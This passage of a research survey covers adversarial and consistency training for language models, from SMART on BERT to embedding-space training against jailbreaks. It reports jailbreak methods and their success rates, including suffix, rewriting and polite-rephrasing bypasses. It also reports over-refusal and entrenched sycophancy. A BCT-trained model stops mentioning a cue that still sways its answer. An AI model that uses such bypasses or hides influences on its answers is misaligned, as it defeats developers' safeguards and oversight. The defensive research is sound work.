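The first term is the ordinary task loss. S is the smoothness term, where x is a sentence's embeddings, x̃ is a perturbed copy and f is the model's output. For classification, ℓₛ is the sum of the KL divergences between the two outputs in both directions. For tasks that predict a number, it is the squared difference between the outputs. B compares the outputs under the new weights θ with those under θ̃, a running average of earlier weights. It keeps fine-tuning from changing the model too quickly and does not perturb the input.

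Jiang and colleagues removed each term in turn from SMART on BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. These are the scores on five standard tests of English:

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | SMART | Without S | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 85.6 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
| QNLI | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| SST-2 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| MRPC | 89.0 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
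| RTE | 63.5 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.2 |

On MNLI, the largest of these datasets, most of SMART's gain depends on the smoothness term. On RTE, where SMART helps most, Bregman proximal point optimisation, which limits how much each update changes the model's outputs, gives 7.3 of the 7.7 points on its own. The remaining 0.4 points equal about one example, since the RTE development set has only 277.

The smoothness term may also be very weak. Jiang and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.00001 on the embeddings. If the gradient of the logit gap has an ℓ1 norm of 1,000, the attack moves the gap by 0.01, and the symmetric KL divergence is at most about 0.000025. Only a norm in the tens of thousands would make the term a noticeable part of the loss. The ablation measured accuracy, not gradients, so it doesn't show how strong the term was.

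SMART's results on unfamiliar text were encouraging but modest. On MNLI, it raised accuracy by 1.6 points on genres of writing absent from training, compared with 1.1 on familiar genres. Ordinary BERT lost only 0.1 points on the new genres, so there was hardly any drop to correct, though Jiang and colleagues took the result as a sign that SMART eases domain shift. ANLI is a harder test, written by people trying to fool language models. Adding SMART to RoBERTa, a larger model, raised overall test accuracy from 53.7% to 57.1% with the same mixture of training datasets. Nearly all of the gain came from the last of the three rounds of questions, while accuracy on the first round fell slightly.

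*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2020) introduced R3F, which takes less compute because it replaces the search for the worst perturbation with random noise, and reported better results than the adversarial methods SMART and FreeLB. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) describes R3F as favouring a locally smooth prediction function. The R3F paper instead argues that ordinary fine-tuning damages the general-purpose representations learned in pretraining, and that R3F preserves them. Random noise controls worst-case slope poorly, so R3F's success suggests that the problem with these fine-tuned models wasn't a lack of worst-case smoothness.

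### Perturbing the embeddings of chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal. Adversarial training against real jailbreaks takes a lot of computation, because finding a good one means searching over combinations of tokens. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) searched over embeddings instead. For each harmful request, ten gradient steps perturb every token's embedding by up to 5–10% of the average embedding length, to make a harmful answer more likely. Training then makes the harmful answer less likely and a refusal more likely on the perturbed input. One version, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's usefulness. Another, CAPO, instead keeps the model close to the original.

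A weight update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 for R2D2, an earlier method that trains on text attacks. The protection carried over to attacks made of real text, including ones in which another language model rewrites the request. On one model, that rewriting attack succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2, but it still often succeeded on Mistral and the small model Phi-3-mini after CAT. With CAPO, every attack on Phi-3-mini failed in the main tests, although these used only 40 harmful requests. Fine-tuning with CAPO but no perturbation brought no gain, which is good evidence that the perturbation matters.

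The models were not stable under all rewordings, however. The training requests were mostly blunt commands, and the models learned to react to that style. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their own models and the R2D2 model tended to refuse blunt requests and accept the same requests phrased politely, whether or not they were harmful. The R2D2 model would refuse "Tell me a story" but tell one if asked "Could you please tell me a story?". Many standard ability tests missed the problem because they don't use the chat format where it appears.

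Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, found much larger costs. They applied CAT to six models and measured how often attacks succeeded. For usefulness, they measured how often an automated judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older model:

| Model | Suffix attack, before → after | Rewriting attack, before → after | Win rate, before → after |
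|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

A suffix attack adds a string of tokens to the end of the request. Mistral became hard to attack but nearly useless, like a model that refuses everything.

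Fu and Wang also wrote that nobody knew why perturbing embeddings protects against text attacks, and offered a first theory. They studied a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from N worked examples in its prompt, while an attacker alters the last M of them by up to ρ each. They proved that the error under attack is at most a constant plus a multiple of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

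where the σ's are the singular values of the embedding matrix (the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions), σ_min is the smallest, and ε is the training budget. A larger budget lowers this bound if the embeddings stay the same. But doubling both the budget and every singular value leaves it unchanged, which is the loophole that Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow closed by rescaling. The bound also improves when the smallest singular value grows alone, if the others are much larger. That makes the embedding steeper in one direction, so the theory doesn't reduce to a smoothness penalty.

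Fu and Wang used the bound to derive an extra penalty on the spread of the singular values. With this penalty, Vicuna's win rate rose from 36.7% to 65.1% and its protection weakened slightly, but Llama-3.1's win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. They also gave the adversarial loss a fifth of its usual weight in these runs, which alone could explain the gains.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some real text attacks to the embedding attacks and has a similar running time.

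### Perturbing the activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs activations deeper in the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats the model as two functions in sequence, one that maps text to activations and one that maps activations to output probabilities. PGD perturbs the activations within an ℓ2 budget to bring out a harmful answer, and training adjusts the second function to give a harmless answer despite the perturbation. Separate training on harmless data preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

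An earlier version, by Casper and colleagues, did not target a particular harmful answer. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, it made models more likely to forget triggers planted in their training data, but only in some cases. Forgetting a trigger this way is a form of stability on unfamiliar prompts, because the defender doesn't need to know the trigger.

Perturbing activations during training smooths, at most, the function from activations to output. The function from text to activations can still turn a small change in wording into a large change in activations. The scale problem also returns, because a perturbation of fixed size has less effect when activations are larger.

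### Consistency training

Consistency training drops the search for a worst case. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, paired each clean prompt with a wrapped copy containing something the model should ignore. This could be a user's wrong guess at the answer, or text meant to get around a refusal. They compared two methods:

- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), from earlier work by Chua and colleagues, trains the model to give the wrapped prompt the answer it gave to the clean one.
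- Activation consistency training (ACT) penalises the squared distance between the model's activations on the two prompts, over the tokens that both share at the end.

BCT and ACT both reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, without lowering scores on a test of general knowledge. BCT was much more effective against jailbreaks, but it also led to more refusals of harmless requests. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two sets, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. The model answered 75.5% of harmless requests that look harmful after BCT, and 88.3% after ACT. Irpan and colleagues expected that adding such requests to the training data would reduce the excess refusals. Their tests mixed jailbreak types that appeared in training with types that didn't,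 so the averages don't isolate performance on new types.

In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained models to ignore arguments for a wrong answer in multiple-choice questions, then tested them on five other kinds of misleading cue. BCT made Llama 3.1 8B less likely to follow these new cues. GPT-OSS-20B improved on the trained cue but not, on average, on the others, and it followed the only cue spread over several turns of conversation more often than before.

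BCT also taught both models to stop mentioning the cue even when it still changed their answer, which makes the influence harder for a person to detect. Imran and colleagues' alternative, rate matching, rewards the model only for picking the suggested answer as often with the cue as without it. Suppose a model picks that answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without. A response that picks it gets a reward of (0.05 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.4) = −0.21, and any other response gets +0.14. On the new cues, rate matching worked as well as BCT for Llama and better for GPT-OSS, and the models mostly kept mentioning the cue. It needed only 64 training questions, but 256 sampled responses to each.

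Consistency training can also reinforce bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave open models various faults, then applied consistency training. ACT and BCT cut the rate of reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) by 55 and 49 percentage points. In models that were already sycophantic, the same methods raised sycophancy by 19 and 10 points on average, though the BCT result varied too much between runs to be statistically significant. These models gave sycophantic answers even to many of the clean prompts, so training copied the fault. Irpan and colleagues avoided this in their jailbreak experiments by keeping only requests that the model refused when given the clean prompt.

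*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that a model trained only to match its outputs across rewordings can fail in an even simpler way, by collapsing to a trivial solution, and adds a loss for answering correctly.

### Harmless rewordings

Language models are unstable even when nobody is attacking them. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that natural rewordings change many individual answers while overall accuracy stays fairly steady. A benchmark score can hide this instability because newly right answers offset newly wrong ones.

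Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, argue that smoothness alone can't fix this. They model typos and formatting changes as random noise on the inputs to some part of the network. With high probability, the output then changes by at most

C + cγ√(2n ln(2m/φ)),

where n is the number of input values, c the largest change to each, γ the Lipschitz constant, m the number of inputs and φ the allowed chance of failure. C is the largest average shift in the output, which occurs when the noise tends to push the output in one direction. If C is large, they argue, shrinking γ won't help.

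That argument fails when γ is defined using ℓ2 distance. The perturbation is then at most c√n long, so no output can shift by more than γc√n, and C has to shrink along with γ. The argument does hold for the second version of the bound, which uses the variance of the change instead of a Lipschitz constant, because an output can shift by nearly the same large amount every time. The proposed remedy, subtracting a constant from the output to cancel the average shift, takes much less compute than retraining, but it helps only on some tasks.

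### Is a gradient penalty at work?

The first-order derivation carries over to embeddings. With an ℓ2 budget of ε for each token, the largest first-order rise in a function is ε times the sum of the ℓ2 norms of its gradients with respect to each token's embedding. In CAT, this gives a gradient penalty on the log-probability of the harmful answer. But the attack isn't chosen to lower the probability of refusal, so to first order the term that encourages refusal contains an inner product of two gradients instead of a norm.

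*UniGame* (2025) derives a similar penalty for perturbations inside a model that handles both images and text, and credits the penalty with the model's improved robustness. But the derivation describes the objective only for small perturbation budgets, and doesn't show that the trained model's gradients shrank or that smaller gradients caused the improvement.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that training with a single gradient step protected about as well as training with ten, though it reduced usefulness slightly more. This fits the gradient-penalty account, because one step is enough when the loss is nearly linear within the perturbation budget, which is also when a gradient penalty approximates adversarial training well.

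The distances fit the smoothness view less well. If two token embeddings have similar lengths and are roughly at right angles, swapping one for the other moves the input by about 1.4 times that length, or 14 to 28 times the training budget. A flat loss within the budget doesn't guarantee a flat loss that far away. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under a text attack, but the p-value they report, 0.0075, corresponds to only four models. The models may instead have learned to recognise harmful requests more reliably, or just to refuse more. Their sensitivity to polite phrasing suggests they partly learned a style.

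*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) comes closer to measuring smoothness. The same text can usually be split into tokens in several ways, and an attacker can exploit an unusual split. Training on random splits made models more robust to this attack and reduced the distances the paper uses as an indicator of local Lipschitz constants. But training and attack both vary the split, so the models could have learned to ignore it, which would itself have reduced the distances.

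Consistency training gives the gradient-penalty account almost no support, because the wrapped prompts are not small perturbations and BCT never differentiates with respect to the input. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the model's answers to clean and wrapped prompts more alike while its activations on them moved further apart. ACT brought the activations together but barely reduced BCT's loss. Stable behaviour therefore doesn't require stable internal representations, and the simplest explanation for BCT's success is that the model learned to ignore the wrappers it was trained on.

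For images, the most informative experiments replaced adversarial training with a gradient penalty and compared the results. The same test is possible for language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists a squared penalty on the embedding gradient, which is essentially double backpropagation applied to text. It describes such penalties as usually needing less compute than adversarial training but sometimes being less effective against targeted attacks. A useful comparison would be to train the same chat model with CAT and with this penalty until both versions were equally useful, then measure their embedding gradients and their resistance to text attacks. If the penalised model had equally small gradients but attacks succeeded against it much more often, CAT's protection would have to come from something other than small gradients.
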